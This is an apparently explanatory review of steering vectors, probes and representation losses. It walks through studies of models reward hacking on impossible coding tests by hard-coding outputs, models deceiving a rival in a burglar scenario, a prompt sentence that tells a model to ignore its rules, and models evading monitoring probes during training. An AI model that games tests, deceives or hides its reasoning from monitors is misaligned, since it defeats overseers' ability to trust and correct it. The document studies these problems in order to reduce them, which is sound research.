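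Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first measuring harm and the second measuring emotive wording. If the harmful texts come from survivors' accounts and average (1, 0.9), while the harmless texts come from product manuals and average (0, 0.1), the direction is (1, 0.8). If the developer instead uses pairs with equally emotive wording, with averages of, say, (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), the direction is (1, 0). The table gives the harm score, h·v, of two texts under each direction.

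| Text | Activation | Score with (1, 0.8) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a harm, calmly reported | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| a trifle, told as melodrama | (0, 1.5) | 1.2 | 0 |

With the unbalanced examples, a complaint about cold soup ranks above an accident report. The accident report correctly ranks higher only if the weight on emotive wording is below two thirds. Steering has the same problem, because adding (1, 0.8) to an activation increases its emotive wording component almost as much as its harm component.

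An ordinary test on new texts from the same two sources would not reveal the fault. The unbalanced direction gives the two sets of texts average scores of 1.72 and 0.08. Even when both directions are scaled to length 1, it separates the averages by 1.28, compared with 1.0 for the clean direction. Emotive wording helps to tell survivors' accounts from product manuals, so a developer who judged the directions by their accuracy on such texts might well prefer the wrong one.

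The same arithmetic applies to hidden harm. Suppose one coordinate measures whether someone is harmed and the other measures whether a reader would say so. If readers label every example correctly, both coordinates average 0 in the harmless set and 1 in the harmful set, so the direction is (1, 1). An obvious harm then scores 2, while a harm that no reader would notice and a convincing false alarm each score 1. If a tenth of the texts that readers labelled as harmful described no harm, the direction becomes (0.9, 1), and the false alarm still scores 1 but the hidden harm scores only 0.9. More labels of the same kind would not help. The developer needs cases in which readers were wrong and the truth came out later, such as early reports praising a drug that regulators eventually withdrew. Even then, the model's training data may include the later news.

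A developer can balance the two sets only on features that somebody has thought of. The sets could differ in length, violent vocabulary, the narrator's point of view, the intention of the person who caused the harm, and the species of the victim. Ten such features with two values each have 1,024 combinations, though a developer can balance the average of each feature without covering every combination. Writing matched pairs by hand is safer, but rewriting a sentence to remove the harm usually changes something else about it.

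Even with a perfectly balanced set of examples, emotive wording might still raise the harm score, because a model's directions often overlap. If the model's directions for harm and emotive wording have a cosine of 0.3 instead of 0, a perfectly balanced set recovers the harm direction exactly, but the melodramatic but trivial example still scores 0.45. That is much better than 1.2, but text with more extreme wording would score higher, and hard optimization tends to find such text.

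### Confounded examples in practice

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a severe case of such confounding. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. It almost always answered "entailment", so it got nearly every true entailment right and missed all 4,957 contradictions, such as the claim that Alice is married to Alice. Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations on successful and failed answers, hoping to supply the missing reasoning.

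Applying the vector only to the kinds of question the model had been failing raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. On questions the model already answered well, the vector lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called many true entailments contradictions. The correct answer to a contradiction question had always been the word "contradiction", so the vector mostly encoded that label. On three other benchmarks, making that label more likely at the output had the same effect as the vector.

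A common safety check would have missed this. Developers often test whether an intervention damages unrelated abilities, such as answering trivia questions, but trivia answers don't use the labels "entailment" and "contradiction". The check has to use similar questions with the same possible answers. Yuan and Vlachos also suggest ways to build a better vector, including balancing successes and failures within each class and removing the component that points to the output labels. The experiment used late layers, where activations are already close to the model's final choice of word. Earlier layers may therefore be less prone to this error, but steering at early layers was weak and unspecific in their tests.

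Balancing had proved insufficient in an earlier experiment. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues built difference-in-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy. They randomized whether the wanted answer was A or B, and where relevant Yes or No, so that the vectors would not just encode a letter or word. For each question they measured steerability, the slope of the model's preference for the wanted answer against the vector's strength, which they varied from −1.5 to 1.5. In several sets, increasing the strength reduced the model's preference for the wanted answer on almost half of the questions.

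The position of the answer still mattered. With one set of questions, the vector worked better when the wanted answer was B, although A and B were equally common in the examples. Balancing makes the average difference between A and B zero, but a vector's effect also depends on the state of the network it is added to, and that state can differ between questions where the wanted answer is A and questions where it is B. The worked example omits this dependence because it treats the model as purely linear.

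Tan and colleagues' vectors transferred fairly well when they added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The rank correlation between steerability on the original and the changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, both old models. Transfer tended to be worse where the unsteered model behaved differently on the two kinds of prompt. This relationship was weak, but it is a problem for developers, who mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't normally do. Steerability also depended largely on the examples, since question sets that worked on one model tended to work on the other.

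Recent work tries to predict which examples will produce a working vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two signs: the differences between paired activations point in similar directions, and the activations with and without the concept form well-separated clusters. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such measures on six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two sets. It correlated with steerability at 0.76, accounting for a little over half of the variance. The correlation held when they controlled for dataset or layer, but they tested only multiple-choice questions and did not show that separation causes steering to work.

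They also looked for an explanation in a simulation in which they knew the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely v matched that direction. This doesn't show that a high ratio means a vector has the right target, because only the target feature had a different distribution in the two sets, and the other features were random noise in both. A feature that regularly accompanies the target raises the ratio while moving v away from the true direction. In the worked example, the squared length of v is 1.64 with the emotive texts and 1 with the balanced ones, so with equal variance the contaminated direction has the higher ratio. A developer can use these measures to discard a vector that is unlikely to do anything, but not to determine whether a vector represents harm or emotive wording.

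### Directions against reward hacking

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tried the whole process on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, doing long programming tasks. Their target was reward hacking instead of harm. They used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems with deliberately corrupted tests. Some tests require two different outputs for the same input, so a program can pass only by cheating, for instance by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected answers.

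Their data consisted of 103 transcripts of the model at work, 42 of which ended in a hack. The transcripts ran to as many as 120 turns and averaged about 80,000 tokens, or fragments of words. Another language model, GLM-5, labelled individual sentences as hacking or not. Its F1 score against human labels was 0.784. F1 combines the share of GLM-5's flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. If the two shares were equal, about one flag in five would be wrong and GLM-5 would miss about one real case in five. Such errors matter more when developers use labels like these to build a training reward, as they do with probes for hallucination.

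The judge also labelled "decline" sentences, in which the model rejects cheating or accepts that it will submit a program that fails. The researchers used 24 of the hacked transcripts to build their vectors, 8 to choose settings, and the other 10 for testing. They built the vectors in three ways.

The researchers built the first vector from the labels. For each transcript, they subtracted the mean activation of the other sentences from that of the hacking sentences, then averaged the differences over transcripts to get a hack vector. They built a decline vector in the same way. The cosine between the two was 0.35, which is a large overlap because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near 0. Both kinds of sentence tend to occur late in the model's reasoning, when it is about to act. To remove the part the vectors share, the researchers scaled both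 to length 1 and subtracted the decline vector from the hack vector.

This did not remove everything connected with finishing. To check, the researchers built a separate direction for approaching the next action, using only turns without hacking or decline sentences. Its cosine with the final hack direction was −0.24, so steering away from hacking also moves the model somewhat towards wrapping up. The labels caused this, because the judge's definition of declining included deciding to end the task with an honest result. Stopping is right when a problem is impossible, but the same push might make the model give up too soon on a problem that is hard but solvable.

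The second vector came from optimization. The researchers took 108 sentences in which the model committed to a hack and paired each with six sentences they had written themselves, to the effect that the model should not cheat and should honestly submit its best attempt. They then searched for a vector that made the hacking sentences less likely and the written ones more likely. If L is the loss on a sentence and λ a target, the search minimized the sum of

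max(0, L − λ)²

over all the sentences. A sentence dropped out of the search once its loss was below the target, which kept the search from pushing a few examples into incoherence. Fixed-vector steering seemed a candidate for acting on a model without any score to maximize, but here the vector itself is the result of minimizing a score.

The third vector came from a written specification. The researchers wrote a list of principles and added it to the prompt. For example, the model must not hard-code expected outputs and must report contradictory tests. The model cited the list in 141 of 146 new transcripts. The vector is the average difference between the reasoning that cited the principles and the rest of the reasoning.

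They then steered the model at layer 35 on every token of its reasoning, with one of three operations. Write p = v·h for the position of an activation h along a vector v of length 1:

- **Addition** is ordinary steering, h + s·v, with the same strength s for every activation.
- **A cap** replaces h with h − max(0, p − τ)·v. Activations above the threshold τ move down to it, and the others stay as they are.
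- **A floor** replaces h with h + max(0, τ − p)·v, which raises activations below τ and leaves the rest alone.

If two activations are at 3 and −6 along the hack direction, adding −4 moves them to −1 and −10, while a cap at −4 lowers the first to −4 and leaves the second at −6. The researchers chose caps partly because brief peaks along the hack direction predicted a coming hack better than the average position did.

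They tested each setting twice on each of 30 tasks. They also gave the model the original problems with correct tests, to see whether steering made it a worse programmer. The table shows some of the settings.

| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| written principles in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| label vector, cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
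| label vector, addition of −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| optimized vector, cap at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| optimized vector, addition of 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| specification vector, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
| specification vector, addition of 16 | 3% | 83% | 68% |

Most of these settings clearly reduced hacking by a large amount, but their effect on programming ability is much less certain. With 60 runs per setting, the 90% confidence interval for the unsteered model's 75% is 65% to 83%, which overlaps with the intervals for both 63% and 82%. Steering may therefore have reduced ability or had no effect on it, and the apparent gain from the best vector may be chance. There is little sign that the label vector made the model give up on solvable problems. The rates of hacking and honest submission don't add up to 100% because in some runs the model did neither, for example when it never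 submitted anything. This happened in 13% of the unsteered runs and 25% of the runs with the label vector capped at −8.

The strongest vector is the hardest to understand. Meek and colleagues used an interpretability method to list the words most closely associated with each vector. The label vector had "trick" and "disguised" at one end and "confirm" and "correct" at the other. The optimized vector that worked best by addition had the digits 1 to 4 at the end they steered towards. A developer could so inspect the label vector for signs of a wrong target, but would have to judge the optimized one almost entirely by the model's behaviour.

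### Hacking in other settings

A vector that encodes reward hacking in general should also work outside programming. Meek and colleagues tested theirs on the School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of tasks in ordinary language that a model can game. They used 91 of 400 prompts to choose new strengths and thresholds and the other 309 for the test. The unsteered model hacked 42% of the time and gave broken answers 4% of the time. Adding the label vector reduced hacking to 28% and also reduced broken answers. The original optimized vector reduced hacking to 23% but raised broken answers to 11%. The researchers also made a new optimized vector, replacing the sentences about submitting a program with simple refusals to cheat. It reduced hacking the most, to 6%, also with 11% broken answers.

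The vectors from the programming tasks were still useful in the new setting, but they removed only roughly a fifth to a half of the hacking there, compared with nearly all of it in the old one. A developer who moves to a new domain has to choose the vectors' strength again and may also have to rewrite the examples. Both require someone to recognize hacking in that domain.

The researchers also had the model write short stories in which a character faces an awkward question, such as whether a stereo worked before he posted it back to the manufacturer. Across six such premises, the character lied 33% of the time without steering, 56% with the strongest push towards hacking, and 27% with the strongest push away from it. The label vector evidently contains something related to dishonesty in general. That may be why it transfers at all, but it also means a tool for preventing cheating in code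 changes how fictional characters behave. The effect was uneven, and for a premise about an exaggerated résumé, the strongest push away from hacking raised lying from 70% to 90%, although each figure comes from only 20 stories.

These experiments support the milder claim that pointing is easier than defining. A couple of dozen labelled transcripts were enough to remove most of the cheating on tasks the researchers had not used to build the vectors. But a page of written principles in the prompt did about as well. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile, and they found that most of the prompt's improvement disappeared when the user added one sentence telling the model to ignore any rule that kept it from passing the tests. They did not report how a steered model responded to the same sentence, so the experiment does not establish that steering is more robust.

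The labels also depended on written definitions. The judge's instructions for "decline" sentences specify that merely noticing a faulty test doesn't count, and that the judge must ignore what the model does afterwards. Separate instructions for classifying code edits treat storing earlier results as a hack if it changes the program's output, but not if it only saves time. Objectives are hard to write because they require such decisions about borderline cases. The researchers could make these decisions with some confidence because nobody can pass a contradictory test honestly, but no comparable fact settles whether a text describes harm.

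### Whose harm the examples include

According to Wehner and colleagues, people usually decide in advance how each example relates to the concept, often through the labels in a dataset. For harm, this means deciding whose injuries count. Suppose a developer takes harmful examples from reports of injuries to people, and harmless examples from a general collection that includes some routine accounts of slaughter on farms. Let the first coordinate measure harm as the model represents it and the second whether the victim is an animal. Injuries to people are at (1, 0), slaughter is at (1, 1), and truly harmless texts are at (0, 0). If a fraction f of the "harmless" set describes slaughter, the direction is

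v = (1 − f, −f)

An injury to a person then scores 1 − f, and an injury to an animal scores 1 − 2f. When f is 0.2, the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, so the animal counts three quarters as much as the person. When f is 0.5, the injury to the animal scores 0. These ratios depend on how often farming appears in a dataset that someone took to be neutral, and nobody chose them.

Leaving animals out of both sets gives a better result in this example. The direction is then (1, 0), and an injury to an animal gets the same score as an injury to a person. The most attractive feature of pointing is that the model's own concept can extend beyond the examples, and perhaps beyond what the developer had considered. However, the example assumes that the model represents the two injuries as equally harmful. A model that learned from human writing may well represent the slaughter of a pig as less harmful than the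 death of a dog, because many of the people who wrote it see it that way. Whether the developer accepts that ranking or corrects it with more examples, they are deciding how much pigs matter morally.

The same problem arises with kinds of harm. A surgeon cuts a patient who has consented, a court sends a man to prison, and a new shop puts an old one out of business. Each causes someone a real loss, and people disagree about whether a model should treat that loss as harm. If the developer labels all these cases as harmless, the direction is likely to lose some of its response to wounds, confinement and poverty in general. If the developer labels them as harmful, the model may avoid discussing surgery. The developer can also leave them out and rely on the model's existing concept, which nobody has examined on these cases.

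The decision may fall to a contractor who labels a few hundred texts in an afternoon, or to a judge model like GLM-5, whose training already influences which losses it treats as important. Using several judges would give a broader range of judgments, but someone would still have to choose the judges and settle their disagreements. Sullberg's requirement of non-exclusion, that developers rule out no class of beings in advance, would keep the accounts of slaughter out of the harmless set. It is less helpful for classifying a text about a farmer who poisons several thousand mice to save a winter's grain.

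## How a loss on representations can be satisfied without the intended change

Once a developer has a direction or a probe, they need a number that training can lower. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, add to the ordinary loss a penalty, ω, which measures how far the model breaks a rule about its concepts, such as "do not base the answer on this one". This penalty is itself an objective, and as with any other objective, the easiest way to lower it may not be the change the developer wanted.

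Such a penalty can supply information that labels lack. Fel and colleagues trained an image model to tell land birds from water birds on 2,066 pictures. Every land bird had a land background and every water bird a water background, so the model could fit the labels by recognizing either the bird or the background. Without a penalty, the model was 51.6% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. They then computed a background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and penalized reliance on it, which raised that figure to between 93% and 97.7%.

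One of these penalties could also be satisfied in an unintended way. It squared the product of two quantities: how strongly the model's answer depended on the background direction, and how strongly the picture activated that direction. The product is zero if the answer doesn't depend on the background, as intended, but also if the model stops representing the background at all. In training, the model's representations of land and water did merge. Penalizing only the first quantity kept them separate.

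A bird classifier can lose information about the background with little harm, but a similar loss could be serious in other models. A model that advises asylum seekers should not treat people of some nationalities as less important, but it needs information about each person's nationality. Fel and colleagues also warn that a specification of this kind "is only as precise as the direction" it uses.

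### Matching losses and self-other overlap

A matching loss pulls two representations together. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, used one to make models less deceptive. They drew on neuroscience that links unusual altruism to a greater overlap between the brain's responses to one's own distress and to other people's. Their method, self-other overlap fine-tuning, makes a network's activations when it reasons about itself resemble its activations when it reasons about someone else. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two:

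L_match = mean of (A_self − A_other)²

Suppose the loss is the squared distance between the activation for "self", (2, 1), and the activation for "other", (1, 3). It starts at 1² + 2² = 5. If the network shrinks both activations tenfold, to (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3), the loss falls by 99%, to 0.05, but the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths stay the same. If the next layer multiplies its input by ten, the model behaves exactly as before, including in how it treats other people.

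The network can also give every input the same activation, say (1.5, 2). The distance is then zero, but the layer no longer carries any information about the input. Comparing angles instead of distances rules out shrinking but not this collapse, because the angle between identical vectors is also zero.

Squared distance also doesn't determine which activation should move. If the activation for Bob moves from (1, 3) to (2, 1), the model may come to treat Bob's interests as its own. If the "self" activation moves from (2, 1) to (1, 3) instead, the model may come to treat its own interests as it used to treat Bob's. A developer who wants the first outcome can hold the "self" activation fixed and train only the activation for Bob.

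The usual remedy for shrinking and collapse is a retention term, which penalizes the model for changing where it should stay the same:

L = L_match + μ·L_keep

L_keep might be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models' answers to a set of ordinary questions. In the example, suppose later layers only partly compensate for shrinking, so shrinking changes ordinary answers by 2 units. Suppose also that the intended change leaves a squared distance of 1 and changes ordinary answers by 0.5 units.

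| Change to the model | L_match | L_keep | Total, μ = 0.1 | Total, μ = 1 | Total, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| shrinking | 0.05 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.05 | 20.05 |
| intended change | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 6 |

The intended change gives the lowest total loss only when the weight μ is between about 0.63 and 8. The model shrinks its activations if μ is below that range and doesn't change at all if μ is above it. In real training, the developer sees only the total, without a label showing which of these outcomes produced it, and so has to try several values of μ and look at how the model behaves. The choice of μ therefore depends on the behavioural test the developer uses.

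The choice of retention texts matters as much. If they include conversations in which the model currently deceives people, the intended change will incur a larger retention penalty, perhaps 3 units instead of 0.5. Shrinking then has a lower loss on both terms, so no value of μ selects the intended change. The developer therefore also needs a set of examples of what should not change.

For language models, Carauleanu and colleagues used no retention term and relied instead on training a single layer with a narrow set of paired prompts. One prompt in each pair says that the model intends to steal an item and has to recommend a room to itself, and the other says the same of Bob. In the test, the model wants to steal the more expensive of two objects, and Bob, a rival burglar, asks which room that object is in. Pointing him to the other room counts as deception.

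| Model | Deceptive answers before | With a request to be honest | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The models remained capable after training. When Bob and the model had seen an object in different places, the first two models still correctly said where Bob thought it was every time, and the third did so 95% of the time. Scores on a general test of ability fell slightly for the two larger models. In a differently worded treasure hunt, the larger models stopped deceiving, but Mistral still deceived more than 99% of the time.

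It is less clear that greater overlap caused the improvement. The mean squared difference across one type of layer fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys. Shrinking all activations by 15% in Mistral and 27% in CalmeRys would have produced the same figures, so the distances alone don't show that the model represents itself and Bob more similarly, though harmless shrinking can't explain why the answers changed. In Gemma this measure didn't change, although deception fell by nine tenths. The researchers then measured the attention layers, where the loss acts, and found that the difference fell from 11 to 7.67.

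The models may also have learned a simpler habit of naming the room with the valuable object, whoever asks. When the prompt has a thief recommend a room to itself, it picks the one with the item it wants. Training the models to represent the prompt about Bob more like this one could teach them the habit, and the resulting answer is honest here because Bob wants the same object. A test in which Bob asks for the cheap object would help distinguish this habit from real concern for Bob's aims.

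Carauleanu and colleagues added a retention term in a simple game where one agent can lure another into a trap. The term penalizes the first agent's velocities for departing from reference velocities. They compare it to the Kullback–Leibler penalty in RLHF and say that it keeps the overlap from being over-optimized. After training, the agent behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive. The formula adds the overlap and retention terms without weighting either, so their balance depends on the units. If the game recorded velocities as numbers ten times larger, retention would count a hundred times as much. The reference velocities also come from the deceptive agent, so giving retention too much weight could preserve the deception.

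### Probe scores as rewards

A loss on a probe score can also be satisfied without the intended change. If the harm score is h·v, for activations h and probe direction v, making h ten times longer raises the score tenfold without changing what h represents. Scaling h to a fixed length prevents this, but the loss can still change the activations without changing the text the model writes. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes a set-up that uses a reward-hacking probe's score both as a loss on activations and as a deduction from the reward. The probe is applied to a single token, after a fixed exchange in which the model affirms that it answered truthfully, so a low score at that token is enough to satisfy the penalty.

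In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could raise its reward only by writing different text. All of them work at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in showing that probes make good rewards.

The researchers wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to make fewer false claims. The original model answered about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law and medicine, four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted nearly five million checkable claims from the answers and looked each one up on the web twice. It found support for 65% and none for 23%, and left the rest undecided. They then trained one probe to find claims in Gemma's activations and another to predict which claims Gemini would find unsupported.

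Gemma then saw each rejected claim again and had to maintain it, correct it or retract it. Gemini judged that only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing. Two more probes learned to predict these grades, and their scores became the reward:

reward = probe score × legibility × substantiveness

The original Gemma read the text to judge whether each repair was legible and substantive. An unreadable repair received a reward of −0.2, while a vague repair or maintaining the claim received zero. The researchers multiplied the reward for retractions by 0.65, because retractions are easier than corrections, and lowered it further whenever retractions made up more than 40% of repairs. They also penalized departures from a reference model, which they updated during training.

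After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, averaged over three runs. The appendix gives enough detail to follow the reduction.

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Points of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 17.5 | |
| trained model alone | 15.8 | 10 |
| with repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| counting the errors it repaired, less the true claims it disputed | 7.4 | 13 |

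Only the first 10 points remain without the probes. The other 35 come from the model making fewer false claims after it has read its own corrections. According to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's announcement of the work, the untrained model gets about 25 points in the same way. Adding the direct effect of its repairs brings the untrained model with probes to roughly 31%, so reinforcement learning accounts for a little under half of the headline figure. Training hardly changed most benchmark scores, and without inserted repairs the model made as many claims per answer as before training.

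### Where the specification sits

The researchers didn't need to write a formula for truth, but they had to make many choices instead. Gemini's instructions define what a claim is, what supports it and what counts as fixing it. In one case, Gemma had invented a motorway collision as an example of severe blood loss, and Gemini counted this as fixed when Gemma replaced it with a general statement about internal bleeding and dehydration. That is defensible, but it lets a model fix a specific falsehood by being less specific. The researchers added the check for substantiveness to limit this.

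After 60 steps, the model had learned the easier skill of retracting false claims. It correctly retracted about half of those the probes caught, up from 13%, but fixed under 3%, down from about 4%. By the end of training, with the reward for retractions adjusted to hold a 60:40 balance between corrections and retractions, it fixed between 13% and 20%.

Another easy way to increase the reward was to stop maintaining flagged claims, even true ones. The probes sometimes flagged a true claim, and the untrained model maintained such claims between 29% and 44% of the time. The trained model almost never did, so it disputed about one true claim per answer, compared with about five false claims that the probes caught. The 58% figure accounts for these wrongly disputed claims. The model changed this way because maintaining a claim was never rewarded. The reward probes also hadn't learned to recognize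 the right response to a true claim, since their training data contained only claims that Gemini had rejected. A better probe for falsehood would flag fewer true claims, but teaching the model to maintain those still flagged would require a different reward.

Gemini also graded the final system, using largely the same instructions. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this makes most labels consistent by construction, and they checked more than 500 examples by hand. If Gemini tends to accept one kind of plausible error, the probes learn to accept it too, training can favor it, and the evaluation misses it.

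### Harder optimization

Goodfire concludes from the experiment that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The design makes this hard to judge, because the reward came from a frozen copy and a change in the model's own representations could not by itself raise it. The experiment does show that 360 steps did not produce text that scored well on the frozen probes while making the repairs worse. In a separate test on the untrained model, using the probes to choose among up to 256 repairs kept improving the results. The paper is more cautious than the announcement and says that further optimization could plausibly make evading the probe easier than learning the behaviour.

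Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, later optimized Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B harder against a harm score. Other developers had already removed the Llama model's refusal behaviour. The reward was the score along a direction computed from harmful and safe answers, again read from a frozen copy of the model. A penalty discouraged departures from the original model. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the harmfulness score fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 in both models. However, the models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests that sounded dangerous, up from 2%.

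With longer training, the answers became long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which also received low harmfulness scores. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so the reward didn't favor useful answers over refusals, and the penalty for departing from the original model was too weak to preserve useful answers. Each setting had a single run, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Prasad and colleagues' readability and substantiveness checks might have prevented the moralizing passages, but those checks are rules about outputs, and shaping representations was supposed to reduce the need for such rules.

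### The case for small probes

Prasad and colleagues argue that a probe is still a safer reward than a large reward model. Many rules fit any limited set of graded answers. A reward model with billions of adjustable weights can learn almost any of them, including one that depends on length or tone. A small probe can only combine features already in the model it reads, so it can express fewer wrong rules. If that model already represents whether it believes a claim, the probe should also need fewer labels to find that representation.

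Their results support part of this argument. For each false claim that the probes had caught, the researchers sampled 256 repairs from the untrained model. Choosing among them with the reward probes gave a successful repair 34% of the time, against 22% with Gemma's own written grades. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about the quality of a repair that is missing from its written grades. In an earlier version of the project, a model trained on those grades made more false claims than before. Fine-tuning on the graded repairs, without reinforcement learning, reduced false claims by 39% with the probes running, compared with 58% for the full system.

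Probes are also cheap to run. The researchers estimate that computing rewards for 300 steps cost $3,818 with probes and would have cost at least $344,064 with Gemini as the judge. The probe figure excludes the labels used to train the probes, which would have cost about $58,000 at the same price per request. Including them reduces the saving on a first run from about ninetyfold to about sixfold. Later runs can reuse the labels, and a developer who discovers an overlooked kind of case can label some examples and retrain a small probe instead of a large model.

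But the reward probes are only relatively small. Each has roughly eight million weights or more and uses attention to combine information across a whole repair. Simpler probes don't always work. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that logistic-regression probes on a response's average or last activation were very sensitive to its length, and that models easily evaded them as responses grew during training. Limiting what a probe can express rules out complicated wrong rules, but the probe can still learn a simple one, such as judging a response by its length.

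Even a linear probe can fit random labels when it has few examples. An activation may contain several thousand numbers, and a linear probe on it can usually fit any labelling of that many texts. This is not a serious worry for Prasad and colleagues, who had almost half a million graded corrections, but it matters more for a developer who trains a probe on a few dozen examples of harm.

A deeper limitation is that the reward also depends on the frozen model. To score a text, the model passes it through 20 or 30 of its 48 layers, which contain billions of weights, and the probe reads the resulting activations. The probe's small size limits how it can misread the activations it learned from. But long training against a reward tends to produce unusual text, which can change the activations in ways that the probe's size does nothing to limit.

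### Tuning a fixed edit

A fixed edit, such as steering with a vector at a set strength, involves no loss while the model runs. It still has an objective in a weaker sense, because someone chooses the strength by measuring the results. Among Meek and colleagues' settings, adding the label vector at −4 produced more honest submissions on the impossible tasks than capping it at −8, but solved fewer of the original problems. A developer choosing between these settings has to decide how many solved problems to give up for each additional honest admission of failure, and the same kind of weighting makes a self-driving car's reward hard to write.

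Choosing the best of several settings is also a mild form of optimization. Suppose 20 settings all have a true solve rate of 75%, and a developer tests each on 60 runs. Chance alone will make the best of them appear to solve about 85%. Testing the chosen setting on new problems corrects this error, but it doesn't correct a fault in the measure, such as counting a program as correct because it passes weak tests.

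A requirement can become a target, as happened when Fel and colleagues selected among their finished models. They chose the version with the lowest harmfulness score among those that still answered at least 80% of safe requests and kept 95% of the original model's usefulness. Three of the four models they selected from training with the harm direction answered exactly 80% of safe requests. On safe requests not used in the selection, these three answered between 67% and 73%.

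Still, picking one of 20 strengths puts far less pressure on a measure than gradient descent on millions of weights does. All 20 candidates are the same simple edit at different strengths, so the search is unlikely to produce an elaborate way of passing the test. A developer can reduce the pressure further by choosing the weakest edit that brings cheating below a preset limit, instead of the edit with the best score. Someone still has to choose the limit and decide what counts as cheating in the test.

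## What optimization does to probes and directions

Training on a probe's reading has a bad reputation among AI safety researchers. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest writers, argued that a developer who optimizes against a detector of unaligned thoughts gets partly more aligned thoughts and partly "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this the most forbidden technique. He argued that developers who have a tool for analysing how a model produces its output should train only on the output and keep the tool for auditing. If they train on what the tool shows, he said, the model learns to obscure its thinking, and they can no longer see that thinking when they most need to. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes and endorses both passages before arguing for an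 exception.

Neither passage shows how many bad habits a developer should expect training to remove and how many to expect it to hide. The proportions depend on how the probe's score influences the activations during training and on which cases the probe misses. Training that removed ninety-nine bad habits and hid one might still be worthwhile if another test could find the hidden one.

### How a probe's score reaches the activations

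A developer who adds a probe to the loss minimizes

L = L_task + λp(h)

where h is the model's activation vector, p(h) is the probe's estimate that h encodes something bad, and λ sets how much that estimate counts. The model's weights, θ, produce h. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂θ = ∂L_task/∂θ + λ · (∂p/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ)

Many simple probes are logistic regressions, p = σ(v·h + c), where v is the probe's direction, c is a constant and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The gradient is ∂p/∂h = p(1 − p)v, so the penalty pushes h in the direction −v, whatever effect that has on the text. If v = (1, 0), c = 0 and h = (2, 3), then p is 0.88. Moving h to (−2, 3) lowers p to 0.12. The model may behave better afterwards, but if its later layers mostly use the second coordinate, it will write much the same things as before.

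Reinforcement learning has no such term. The model samples an output y and receives a reward, R(y) = R_task(y) − λp(h). A policy gradient then changes the weights in the direction

∇J = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y)]

where J is the average reward, E is an average over sampled outputs, and π(y) is the probability of y. The probe affects only the number R(y), and ∂p/∂h appears nowhere. There is a subtlety if the probe reads the model in training instead of a frozen copy. R(y) then depends on the weights too, and the exact derivative of the average reward has an extra term, −λE[∂p/∂θ]. Standard methods leave this term out because they treat each reward as a fixed number.

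But selection among outputs remains. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out its strength for GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If the model gives answer A with probability q and otherwise gives B, the expected push towards A is

(n − 1) · q(1 − q) · (μ_A − μ_B)

where n is the size of the group and μ_A and μ_B are the average rewards of the two answers. The push favors whichever answer pays more. With groups of eight, the factor in front of the reward gap is 1.75 when the model gives each answer half the time, but only 0.07 when it gives A once in a hundred. At q = 0 it vanishes, because training can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives.

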